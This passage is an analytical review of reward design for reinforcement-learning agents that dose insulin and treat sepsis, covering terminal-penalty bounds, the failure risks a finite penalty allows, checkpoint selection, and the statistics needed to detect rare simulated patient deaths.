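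The threshold grows exponentially with T/τ, where τ is the agent's horizon, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ). With five-minute steps, τ is about eight hours when γ is 0.99 and 47 minutes when γ is 0.9. At the lower γ, T/τ is about five for a death four hours away.

They illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses a point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains a point per unit of time while falling. If the horizon and the fall are each 1 unit long, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4. If the fall takes 3 units instead, the minimum is 39.

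A longer horizon does not always help, because with negative rewards it also strengthens the incentive to end the episode. The table gives the single penalty required under Thomas and colleagues' bound for the Magni reward, with a worst score of 402 and five-minute steps.

| Discount factor | Failure after 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14,000 | 632,000 | 53 million |
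| 0.99 | 45,000 | 65,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.999 | 407,000 | 422,000 | 440,000 |

For a four-hour delay, the required penalty is smallest when γ is about 0.98. It rises at lower values because the delayed penalty is discounted more heavily, and at higher values because the losses the agent could escape are larger. A designer who changes γ has to recalculate the penalty.

Massiani and colleagues conclude from the exponential that when one doomed state leads to another, the penalty should go on the earlier one. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* does something similar by applying its penalty to a predicted reading of 39 or lower. Moving the penalty from four hours after the dose to one hour after it reduces the required size by a factor of 44 when γ is 0.9, but by only about 30% when γ is 0.99.

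Their second example, a simulated satellite, shows how the ordinary reward can raise the threshold. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. When the agent earns a point only at the ideal orbit with no radial speed, any penalty above zero is enough. When it earns a point for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because a satellite that is about to crash can still collect points as it passes that height. When the reward function instead deducts points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to reach 136.

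Glucose rewards have both problems. A score based on the current reading peaks as an overdosed patient's glucose falls through 120 mg/dL, just as the satellite collects reward on its way to a crash. A danger score penalizes the agent for ordinary, survivable highs, which lowers the return from staying inside the kernel. Including insulin on board or the direction of glucose change in the reward would reduce the terminal penalty needed.

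### When doses have less control over the outcome

Both results so far assume that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. Their *Minmax penalty* is meant to be the smallest one that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure, whatever the other rewards are. Apart from a minor condition, its size is

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

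D is the maximum expected length of an episode, in steps. K measures control, or how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 when they have almost no effect on it.

Their smallest example has a start, an unsafe state one step away, and a goal two steps away. The agent loses 1 point with each move. With a penalty of 1, the agent enters the unsafe state because that route is shorter. When moves always succeed, D is 2 and K is 1, so any penalty above 2 makes the agent go to the goal instead. When moves sometimes fail, reaching the goal takes longer and is less certain, so the penalty must be larger.

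The formula applies to undiscounted rewards. In a ten-day insulin episode of 2,880 steps with full control, the Magni reward would need a penalty of 402 × 2,880, or nearly 1.2 million. If K were 0.5, the penalty would need to be twice as large.

K is hard to determine for drug dosing. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define it through the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. That difference is zero if two policies are equally safe, so they presumably mean only policies that differ in safety. Because doses are continuous, two policies might differ by only a hundredth of a unit of insulin, and their probabilities of failure by one in a billion. K is then almost zero and the required penalty almost unlimited. The penalty must be this large because the goal requires the agent to take even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, however much glucose control worsens.

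The paper also states that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, but this is not always true. If reaching the goal earns a large reward and each step subtracts little from it, an agent avoids the unsafe state even when the penalty for entering it is very small.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes. A safe dose leads to failure with probability at most p, and an unsafe one leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. They state that q cannot exceed p, but then no penalty could satisfy this condition. The extension does make sense if unsafe doses are clearly more likely to end in failure than safe ones. Suppose a safe dose has a 1% chance of ending in failure and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of doing so within four hours. The bound for the Magni reward is then about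 133,000, which is twice the figure when outcomes are certain and more than Fox and colleagues used.

### The price of a small risk

When every policy carries some chance of failure, a finite penalty lets the agent trade a higher chance of failure for better rewards before it. With the penalty of 100,000 and γ at 0.99, lowering the Magni score by one point on every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. A 0.1% chance of immediate failure lowers the expected return by the same amount, so the agent will accept up to that chance in exchange for the lower score. If the failure would come four hours later, discounting raises the limit to 0.16%.

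A policy may also run a small risk on every step instead of taking a single gamble. If the terminal penalty is 100,000 points, the agent will accept a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per step to save one point per step, because the average penalty is then also one point per step. At 288 steps a day, that risk adds up to a 65% chance of failure within a year.

| Terminal penalty | Single chance accepted | Continuing risk accepted, over ten days | Over a year |
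|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1% |

The figures are upper limits on the chance of failure an agent would accept to lower its average risk score by one point. Real policies can be much safer, because the doses that lower the Magni score often lower the chance of failure too. But the table shows why a penalty that easily removes the incentive to overdose on purpose may do little about rare accidents. If one ten-day run in 1,000 ends in failure, the penalty of 100,000 adds an average of about 0.035 points per step. Eliminating those failures would improve the return by about half a percent, given a median risk of 6.5, and an agent could easily gain more by reducing high blood glucose after dinner.

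When the reward for good control is large, an agent can accept an alarming risk of death to improve control. *The impact of temporal resampling* multiplies positive rewards by ten, so a steady glucose reading of 112 mg/dL earns 51 points per step and a steady 150 earns about 32, although both are comfortably in range. Over a 48-hour episode with discounting, the difference adds up to about 1,800 points. Immediate failure incurs the 10,000-point penalty and forfeits about 4,800 points of reward. An agent maximising this return would therefore accept roughly a 12% chance of killing the patient to hold glucose at 112 instead of 150. The simulator may never offer such a choice, but the reward doesn't rule out the agent taking it.

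Verbal instructions can leave the size of a penalty unspecified. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a glucose task whose description tells the agent to "absolutely avoid" any state that ends the simulation or kills the patient. Taken literally, that means an infinite penalty, which would make an agent facing any unavoidable risk ignore everything except survival. A second description, for a reward based on financial costs, gives a rate that a clinician can at least object to: one time step of hypoglycemia costs as much as 0.4 units of insulin.

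A designer could choose the penalty by working backwards from an acceptable failure rate. If the designer would accept at most one extra failure per 100 patient-years to reduce risk by one point per step, the penalty must be about 10.5 million, a hundred times the value Fox and colleagues used. This differs from limiting the failure rate directly, because a fixed penalty does not guarantee any particular rate.

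### A complication for soft actor-critic

Fox and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for randomness to the return, scaled by a parameter called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. A larger penalty makes the fatal actions less likely, and above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action is safe.

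This suits how Fox and colleagues tested their agents. They switched off random sampling and gave the dose at the centre of the policy's distribution. But the threshold rises with the temperature, which they let the algorithm adjust during training, so a penalty that was sufficient at one stage might not have been at another.

The bonus also has an advantage. Fewer actions are safe near a dangerous boundary, so a policy rewarded for keeping more actions available stays further away. In the 2025 experiments, the reward was highest when a simulated pendulum leaned towards 40 degrees, but at higher temperatures the pendulum stood more upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A one-legged robot was sometimes even more cautious and learned to stand still instead of hopping, which still earned the reward for staying healthy.

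### What a very large penalty costs

In theory, a terminal penalty can be too small but never too large. Massiani and colleagues warn that this no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values, because its estimates for safe states and for states where failure is unavoidable then affect each other.

Suppose two patients are both at 90 mg/dL. The first can recover and has a value of about −650. The second has slightly more insulin still to act, will reach failure in four hours, and has a value of about −62,000. The network has to learn very different values for nearly identical inputs. If its estimate for the first patient gives even 1% weight to the second patient's value, that estimate almost doubles in magnitude. The agent then avoids safe states, including ones it would need to visit to learn good control after meals.

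Sensor noise adds to the problem. Fox and colleagues' sensor reads 40 whenever true glucose is below 40, so a patient at 38 and a patient at 12 can have the same latest reading, though only one is about to trigger the penalty. Past readings and doses help distinguish them, but not perfectly. Suppose 1 in 100 visits to some apparent state ends in the penalty. The average penalty per visit is 1,000 points, but each visit results in either 0 or 100,000, so the standard deviation is nearly 10,000. The agent would need about 10,000 visits to estimate the average to within 10%. Until then, its estimates can be off by more than the few hundred points that separate good glucose control from mediocre control.

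Fox and colleagues reduced this effect by training with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly with large ones. An unexpected penalty of −100,000 then has much less influence on a single update than it would with squared error, but the network may need more such updates to learn how bad the outcome is.

Rescaling the rewards keeps the numbers manageable but does not remove the imbalance. *The impact of temporal resampling* standardises its rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before offline training. If 1 step in 10,000 carries the penalty of 10,000, the penalty alone contributes a standard deviation of 100. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the 19-point difference in reward between readings of 112 and 150 to less than 0.2, while the penalty is still close to 100. If the average reward is positive, subtracting the mean also lowers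 every reward by the same amount. This makes continuing less valuable, so the penalty has to outweigh a greater incentive to end the episode.

In experiments outside medicine, larger penalties slowed training. Thomas and colleagues tried several fixed values of C on simulated robots and found that larger values led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower learning. In a grid with a lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the agent kept falling into the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to train when it was large. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can also make policy updates more erratic and the resulting behaviour too conservative.

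An agent that receives a huge penalty early in training may stop trying useful actions, so an insulin-dosing agent may withhold doses. One remedy is to start from a competent policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a simulated drone, starting the penalised agents from a policy that could already follow a path. Another is to start with a small penalty and raise it in stages, which *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes as a response to numerical instability.

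### Setting the penalty automatically

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates C after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so the designer has to supply only the horizon H. They used ten steps for their robots. Ten five-minute steps would be too short for insulin, because its glucose-lowering effect has not peaked after 50 minutes. The formula can easily take a longer horizon, but the algorithm also uses a learned model to predict that far ahead, and the model's errors accumulate.

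Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid estimating D and K. Their agent sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far, and applies it each time it enters an unsafe state. In the lava grid, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became less reliable. In a harder task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching obstacles, the method led to far fewer failures than two algorithms that limit a separate safety cost, but the robot also earned less reward. Because the agent keeps the most extreme estimates it has ever made, a brief error in the value network can raise the penalty permanently.

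Recent work adjusts the penalty continuously instead of looking for one correct value. *SIT-LMPC* (2026), a method for controlling systems that repeat a task, simulates possible paths at each moment and looks for penalty settings that produce acceptable ones, because arbitrarily large constant penalties favour safety at the expense of performance. *OSIL* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive penalty coefficients for an agent that learns from recorded behaviour. In one navigation task, with five training runs per setting, the adaptive version consistently learned safer policies but was still sensitive to the coefficient's starting value. Neither method deals with a delay of several hours between a mistake and its consequence.

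A common way to adapt a penalty is to raise it when the agent exceeds a safety budget and lower it when the agent is within budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the optimal penalty jumps from zero to its maximum as the average cost crosses the budget. Smoother versions can still react only after a violation, and they lag when cost estimates arrive late. The paper proposes a gradual response that can begin while the policy is still within budget. For insulin dosing, such a rule would need to track an earlier warning sign than death. Fatal lows are so rare in a reasonably trained policy that the penalty could fall for thousands of simulated days before the next death raised it, whereas time below 54 mg/dL can be measured every day.

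## How much does the reward change the risks of the learned policy?

To measure how a reward affects patients, researchers have to compare agents that differ only in their reward. Most insulin studies also change the learning algorithm, the state or a safety rule. Many report only time in range, which doesn't distinguish a mild blood glucose high after lunch from a fatal low. A policy's *risk profile* consists of time spent low, time spent high, severe events and catastrophic failures, and a change to the reward can improve one of these while worsening another.

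### Lows, highs and failures in the same test

Fox and colleagues tested each method on 9,000 ten-day runs, using 30 virtual patients, three training runs per patient and 100 test runs per trained agent. They compared their agents with a PID controller, the most common type of algorithm in commercial closed-loop systems. A PID controller sets the dose based on how far glucose is currently above a target, how far it has strayed from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. They counted a run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is very unlikely.

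| Method | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 1.98% | 24.71% | 0.12% (about 11 runs) |
| Agent trained from scratch | 0.73% | 26.17% | 0.07% (about 6 runs) |
| Agent adapted from another patient | 1.04% | 26.60% | 0.22% (20 runs) |
| Standard background and mealtime doses, meals announced | 2.60% | 23.85% | 0.26% (about 23 runs) |
| PID controller, meals announced | 3.23% | 18.74% | 0 |
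| Agent, meals announced | 0.00% | 22.36% | 0 |

Based on median times across runs, patients spent 18 fewer minutes a day with low blood glucose under the agent trained from scratch than under the PID controller without meal announcements, but 21 more minutes a day with high blood glucose.

The reward alone does not explain this difference, because Fox and colleagues also tuned the PID controller for each patient to minimize the same Magni danger score that the agent learned from. The agent lowered that score more, probably in part because it recognized meals sooner. Its insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with roughly 60 minutes for the PID controller.

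The difference in catastrophic failures (6 against 11) is too small to interpret, because a gap that large would turn up about one time in three even if the two methods were equally safe.

Time spent low is also a poor guide to catastrophic failures. The PID controller with meal announcements had the highest median time low of any method but never caused a failure, while the agent adapted from another patient had a third as much and caused 20. Fox and colleagues do not report time below 54, which falls between these two measures, so a reader can't tell how often their patients reached levels that might cause confusion or a seizure.

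According to the study's abstract, total time low fell from 4,610 days to 6, apparently comparing standard doses with the agent that received meal announcements. That does not fit the detailed results. In a quarter of that agent's runs, patients were low for at least 0.9% of the ten days, and those runs alone add up to about 200 days of time low.

### What the terminal penalty changed

In one experiment, Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of the terminal penalty of 100,000 by training agents from scratch for six patients, with and without it. The penalty reduced the share of test runs ending in catastrophic failure from 4.2% to 0.2%. If each patient had 100 test runs, failures fell from about 25 to 1, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

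The reported results do not include time low and time high for the two versions, so the experiment does not establish how much the penalty worsened everyday control. But it severely worsened control for one virtual patient, adolescent 2, whose agent learned to give no insulin at all and who spent 97% of the time above the target range.

This happened because Adolescent 2, even without insulin, never reaches the upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL that triggers the penalty. The other 29 patients pass it within ten days without insulin, so an agent that withholds insulin from them receives the penalty. With the constants that Fox and colleagues publish, holding a patient at 400 mg/dL forever loses about 5,000 points after discounting, the same expected loss as a 5% chance of an immediate terminal penalty. Early in training, when doses are nearly random, giving insulin can easily be riskier than that.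 The agent learned to stop dosing and then stopped exploring, so it never learned that small doses were safe.

Adolescent 2 was one of the six patients in the penalty experiment. An agent that gives no insulin cannot cause fatally low blood glucose, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving this patient untreated. Fox and colleagues do not break the failures down by patient, but they list adolescent 2 among the four patients most prone to failure. This patient could have accounted for all the failures without the penalty, if a quarter of the patient's runs failed.

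Their definition of catastrophic failure also does not cover this kind of harm. Ten days without insulin would put most people with type 1 diabetes in hospital with ketoacidosis, but the run counts as a success because glucose never falls below 5. When the researchers started training from another adolescent's agent, which already gave reasonable doses, the same patient's time above range fell to 39%. That version also used the positive offset instead of the terminal penalty, so the starting point alone may not explain the improvement.

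### Choosing which version of the agent to keep

Training does not improve a policy steadily. An agent that doses well after 200 rounds of training may dose dangerously after 210. Fox and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the agent, called a *checkpoint*, after each of 300 rounds, and tried each one on a ten-day validation run with its own random meals and sensor noise. They then compared three ways to choose the checkpoint for the final test:

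- With the last checkpoint, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure.
- With the checkpoint that had the lowest average danger score in validation, nearly a fifth did.
- With the lowest-scoring checkpoint among those that kept glucose above 30 mg/dL throughout validation, 0.07% did.

All three rules used agents trained with the same reward. Depending on when the designer stops training, that reward can therefore produce a policy under which half of the simulated patients die within ten days or one under which fewer than one in a thousand die.

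The checkpoint with the lowest danger score can be so dangerous because the score is an average over ten days, which a short, deep low barely changes. An hour at 30 mg/dL raises the average by about 0.5 points, while the middle half of the test runs had averages between 4.8 and 9.3. A checkpoint that nearly kills the patient one evening can still have the lowest score if its control is tight the rest of the time. Picking the lowest of 300 noisy scores also favours checkpoints whose ten test days happened to be easy.

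The 30 mg/dL rule works because it depends on the single worst reading. A ten-day run is too short to detect a policy that fails once in a hundred runs, so the drop from nearly 20% to 0.07% suggests that most failures came from policies that failed often.

Fox and colleagues also tested other changes to training. The table lists them alongside the terminal penalty, which is the only change to the reward.

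| Change | Patients | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the terminal penalty | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Use new random meals and sensor noise in every training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |
| Keep the lowest-scoring checkpoint instead of the last | 30 | Almost 50% | Nearly 20% |
| Also exclude checkpoints that reached 30 mg/dL | 30 | Nearly 20% | 0.07% |
| Keep the best of three training runs | 30 | 0.07% | 0 |

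The rows cover different groups of patients, so they give only a rough ranking of the changes. But varying the meals and noise reduced failures nearly as much as the penalty did, and the checkpoint rule probably reduced them more than either. If the researchers applied their usual checkpoint rule in the penalty experiment, as seems likely, neither the rule nor the penalty was enough alone. With the rule but no penalty, 4.2% of runs failed in six patients, and with the penalty but no rule, nearly a fifth failed across all 30. Training length also mattered. Agents trained from scratch for fewer than 50 rounds, or 1,000 simulated days, failed in more than 17% of test runs.

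### How many runs reveal a rare failure?

The agents adapted from other patients failed in 20 of 9,000 runs. When Fox and colleagues looked only at the first five test seeds, the random numbers that determine meals and sensor noise, they found no failures. With 30 patients and three agents each, even five seeds make 450 runs, or more than 12 years of treatment.

At a failure rate of 20 in 9,000, 450 runs would produce one failure on average and none about 37% of the time, so the result was not bad luck. A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If all n runs succeed, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

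| Ten-day runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate per run | Same rate over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 450 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

Fox and colleagues kept the best of three training runs and reported no deaths in 3,000 simulated runs. That result is still compatible with 4% of simulated patients dying each year. Viroonluecha and colleagues' best agents completed all 600 of their ten-day runs, which is compatible with a death rate of 0.5% per run, or about 17% a year. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. The virtual patients also cannot save themselves by eating.

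Comparing two good policies takes even more data. To tell a true failure rate of 0.07% from one of 0.12% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 60,000 runs of each policy, or more than 1,600 simulated years per policy. Few reward comparisons will be that large, so researchers usually have to compare more common outcomes, such as time below 54, and assume that rare failures follow the same pattern, though the PID results suggest they may not.

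An average over patients can also hide one patient at high risk. Fox and colleagues found that one virtual patient, adult 9, reliably had the highest failure rate. If all six failures of the agents trained from scratch had occurred in adult 9, that patient's failure rate would be 2% per ten-day run, or about 50% a year, and the rate for everyone else would be close to zero.

Longer runs reveal more failures, mostly because they contain more days. The researchers found 20 failures with ten-day runs and 5 with three-day runs. If the daily risk had been constant, the three-day runs would have produced 6.

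### Comparing reward functions directly

Zhu and colleagues changed the parts of the reward other than the terminal penalty. Time in range varied from 75% to 93% across the four sets of penalties they compared. Only the reward changed, so the comparison isolates its effect. But the pump could also deliver glucagon, which raises glucose and makes a low less dangerous, so the ranking may not hold for a pump that delivers only insulin.

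Zhu and colleagues reported time below and above the target glucose range only for the best-performing reward, in 90-day tests of agents adapted to individual patients. With insulin and glucagon, ten adults spent 86% of the time in range, 1.9% below and 13.8% above. A standard treatment that stops background insulin when glucose is low, used for comparison, gave 78% in range, 2.9% below and 19.6% above. The difference combines the effects of the reward, the learning algorithm, the second hormone and the agent's safety rule.

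Calculating rewards on existing data is an easier way to compare them. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, used records from 100 people who wore a commercial closed-loop system made by their company, Diabeloop. They totalled each recorded day's reward under several candidate functions, then checked how closely the totals followed time in range, time low and other clinical measures. The Magni score and a triangular reward had the weakest correlations with time in range and time low.

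This looks surprising for the Magni score, which penalizes lows so heavily. The likely reason is that the patients spent only 1.3% of their time low and 30% high. If a typical low was 62 mg/dL and a typical high was 220, the highs contributed about seven times as much to the day's Magni total as the lows did. An agent that is still learning causes many more lows, so the balance would be different for it.

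A deeper problem with this method is that correlations on recorded days test only whether a reward ranks outcomes sensibly, not whether an agent can learn from it or what the agent will do to get more of it. The daily total of the yes/no reward is the same as time in range, so the two correlate perfectly. Yet when Beolet and colleagues trained agents on this reward, some could not bring glucose down after meals because it gave them too little information at high readings.

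The same study measures the parts of a risk profile separately. After training an agent on any reward, the researchers train a second network to predict a different return, in which each low reading counts as 1 and every other reading as 0. With γ at 0.99, a predicted return of 4 corresponds to 4 × (1 − 0.99), or 4% of the time spent low. They do the same for time in range and time high. The estimates need no simulator, but they are not always accurate, and Beolet and colleagues consider them better for ranking policies than for predicting exact percentages.

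Two comparisons from 2026 add little evidence. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested the spline reward by changing only the reward, but it compared training curves rather than patients' glucose.

Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) address this question directly in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*. They trained a dosing agent on data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They tried three target ranges, then added penalties to the reward one at a time: a heavier penalty for low glucose than for high, a penalty for rapid changes in glucose, and a penalty for insulin still active in the body. They conclude that the heavier penalty for lows consistently reduced time below range and hardly affected time in range.

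This is expected from the arithmetic of exchange rates, but the evidence for it is thin. Taku and colleagues give no figures in their results section for the different versions of the reward. They trained the agent for only ten episodes and acknowledge that it had not fully converged. Their main results are also hard to interpret. The abstract reports a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL under the agent, with 64% of time in range. If both were true, and no reading was below 40 mg/dL, patients would have had low glucose at least a fifth of the time. Elsewhere, the article gives the same 80 mg/dL as a single simulated reading at noon.

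### Different risks from the same reward

Several experiments kept the reward fixed and changed something else, which gives a sense of how much the policy's risks depend on factors other than the reward. In the small study by Basu and colleagues, every agent had the same reward, and the one without information about earlier doses overdosed the patient. The researchers had picked their virtual patient at random, and it was adult 9, who had the most failures in Fox and colleagues' tests.

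In the final tests, that agent gave 1 unit of insulin at every step, the smallest nonzero dose available. If a step lasts five minutes, this comes to 288 units a day, more than four times the 67 that the simulator lists as adult 9's daily requirement. The reward penalized insulin, but it subtracted only 0.1 points for a 1-unit dose, while it added 10 for a reading in the target band. The agent that tracked active insulin also gave 1-unit doses, but it paused between them.

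The choice of learning algorithm can matter just as much. Before comparing rewards, the designers of the spline reward trained three standard algorithms on the same task, with network structures and training settings as similar as possible. In 100 one-day tests, PPO kept glucose in range 76% of the time, with severe lows 0.07% of the time and severe highs 0.23%. DDPG kept it in range 55% of the time and left it high 42% of the time. SAC, the algorithm that Fox and colleagues used, controlled lows well but left glucose high 47% of the time. A designer who tried only SAC might have concluded that the reward was too cautious.

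The complete system combines PPO with a model that predicts glucose and a limiter that overrides unsafe doses. It kept adults in range 72.5% of the time, an improvement of 2.54% on the baseline model, without more severe lows or highs. Since the reward is only one of several parts, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the spline. Rare failures are also unlikely to appear in one-day tests.

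Beolet and colleagues found that time spent with low blood glucose varied even more among three algorithms that learn from recorded data. They tested the trained agents on simulated patients, and every test also used a standard calculator for mealtime doses and a rule that stopped insulin when low blood glucose seemed likely.

| Policy | Time below 70 | Time below 54 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
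| The existing commercial algorithm | 3.6% | 1.4% | 26.5% |
| TD3-BC, which stays close to recorded doses | 2.7% | 0.9% | 22.9% |
| BCQ, which chooses among doses like the recorded ones | 3.9% | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| CQL, which lowers its estimates for unfamiliar doses | 9.9% | 5.1% | 32.3% |

The best agent reduced both low and high blood glucose, so reducing one does not always mean accepting more of the other. The worst agent kept patients below 54 mg/dL more than 5% of the time, even with the rule that stopped insulin; the international limit is 1%. But the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the researchers tuned the state, the settings and the choice of reward as they went. The agents may not all have learned from the same reward function.

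The risks also depend on which hormones the pump can deliver. Zhu and colleagues used the same reward for pumps with and without glucagon. In adolescents, adding glucagon cut time with low glucose from 5.5% to 2.6% and time with high glucose from 28.6% to 18.5%. With insulin alone, the agent exceeded the 4% limit on time below 70 mg/dL. A heavier penalty for low glucose might have brought it under the limit, but would probably have increased time with high glucose.

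### Insulin after heart surgery

Desman and colleagues used patient records to estimate the return their policy, which recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery, would have earned. They compared it with the return of the doses clinicians had given. In 920 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, the policy's estimated return was 0.0 and the clinicians' was −1.29. In 649 patients from other hospitals, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02.

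These returns are hard to translate into harm. With the study's discount factor of 0.67, a return of −1.29 corresponds to an average reward of about −0.43 an hour, the reward for a steady glucose of either 103 or 201. A return of 0 corresponds to a steady 128 or 187. The policy's higher return could therefore come from preventing dangerous lows and highs, or from letting patients at a harmless 103 drift up to 128. The second change would not count as better control under the study's own definition of good control, which is 70 to 180. The study does not estimate how often the policy would have caused a low.

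The recommended doses fit the shape of the reward, which is highest between 140 and 180 mg/dL. The policy recommended less insulin than clinicians gave below 180 and more above 200. The largest disagreements were at about 140, the lower end of the reward's peak range. In the 10% of cases where the two differed most, clinicians at the first hospital had given an average of 5.9 units, and the policy recommended 1.8. These smaller doses should reduce hypoglycemia. But the pattern may not be due to the reward alone. Desman and colleagues did not train agents with other rewards for comparison, and their learning algorithm, a version of CQL, also discourages doses that are unusual in the data.

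The most direct evidence on safety comes from doctors' ratings of insulin plans for 20 of the patients. Eight clinicians wrote plans for these patients, and two senior intensive care doctors rated the clinicians' and the policy's plans for risk of hypoglycemia, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing who or what had written them. The policy's plans did as well as the clinicians' or better on all three, even though the clinicians had each patient's full record, including later glucose readings, and the policy had only the information available at each hour. However, 20 patients are too few to reveal a rare mistake, and nobody received the recommended doses. The records also contain limited evidence on hypoglycemia, since fewer than 8% of patients had any glucose reading below 70.

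The way the researchers chose their final policy probably inflated the first result. They trained 200 models, kept the one with the best estimated return after allowing for uncertainty, and reported its results on the same 920 patients they had used to choose it. The policy's advantage over clinicians was 1.29 in that group and 0.39 at the other hospitals. Differences between hospitals may account for much of the drop, but the best of 200 noisy estimates is also likely to be too high. The researchers did not separately exclude models that risked severe lows, the step that made the greatest difference in Fox and colleagues' simulations.

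## What happens when the reward is built from hospital records?

Desman and colleagues' agent learned from the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Each hospital record contains one course of treatment and one outcome, so the terminal reward is a label for that outcome, positive if the patient lived and negative if the patient died. The algorithm uses this label to evaluate every dose in the record, but it cannot try a different dose to see what would have happened. In Fox and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the penalty of 100,000 follows from the agent's own doses, and the agent can try a smaller dose in the next episode to see whether the patient survives.

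Many of those deaths also have causes other than the dose. Doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, so high doses are associated with death even when they help. An algorithm can correct for this *confounding* only to the extent that its state includes how ill each patient was.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. In its worst form, septic shock, blood pressure stays low even after the patient receives fluids. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital death rate for septic shock at over 40%. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise the pressure, but they still disagree about how to balance the two.

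The best-known attempt to learn that balance from data is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They cut each record into four-hour steps and sorted patients' readings into 750 states. At each step the agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not, and zero at every other step. Because there are no other rewards, using ±1 instead would produce the same best policy.

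Komorowski and colleagues took two precautions against misleading deaths and lucky survivals. They left out patients whose doctors had apparently stopped vasopressors because further treatment seemed futile. Including them would have given the algorithm many cases in which death came shortly after the drug was stopped. They also excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data. Even so, five is a small number. In this group 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, so if five patients receive a dose that makes no difference, there is a 35% chance that all five survive. An algorithm that picks the best-looking of up to 25 options will therefore sometimes pick one that looks best only by chance.

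The designer also has to decide how long to keep counting deaths. Only 7.4% of the patients died in intensive care, so a reward for leaving intensive care alive would have counted about three in five of those who died within 90 days as successes. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, still prefer survival to discharge from intensive care, because a death two months after discharge may have little to do with a dose given on the first night. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, chose 90 days because some dying patients ask to go home and would otherwise count as survivors.

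### Adding organ failure and lactate

A reward given once per patient provides little information about which dose helped. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), survival-only rewards are simple and hard to misspecify, but learning from them takes more data, and estimates of a policy's value become noisier.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had already tried a reward with more feedback. It uses the SOFA score, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. At every four-hour step the agent receives

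r = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

and at the end +15 if the patient survived intensive care or −15 if not. The tanh function levels off at 1, so lactate never adds or subtracts more than 2 points per step. Raghu and colleagues wanted the intermediate rewards to stay small beside the terminal one, and they settled on the weights by experiment.

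*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the same reward components with different weights, also chosen after trying several. Its lactate term, as printed, subtracts a reading from itself. In the table, this is assumed to be a misprint.

| | AI Clinician | Raghu and colleagues | *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | ±100 | ±15 | ±25 |
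| Each point that SOFA rises | 0 | −0.125 | −1 |
| Each step with SOFA steady at 10 | 0 | −0.025 | −1 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | 0 | −1.52 | −1.52 |

Raghu and colleagues' version penalizes a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L as much as a SOFA rise of 12 points, half the scale. The 2022 version penalizes it as much as a SOFA rise of 1.5 points. I know of no clinical argument for either ratio in these papers, and the first makes the SOFA term nearly irrelevant.

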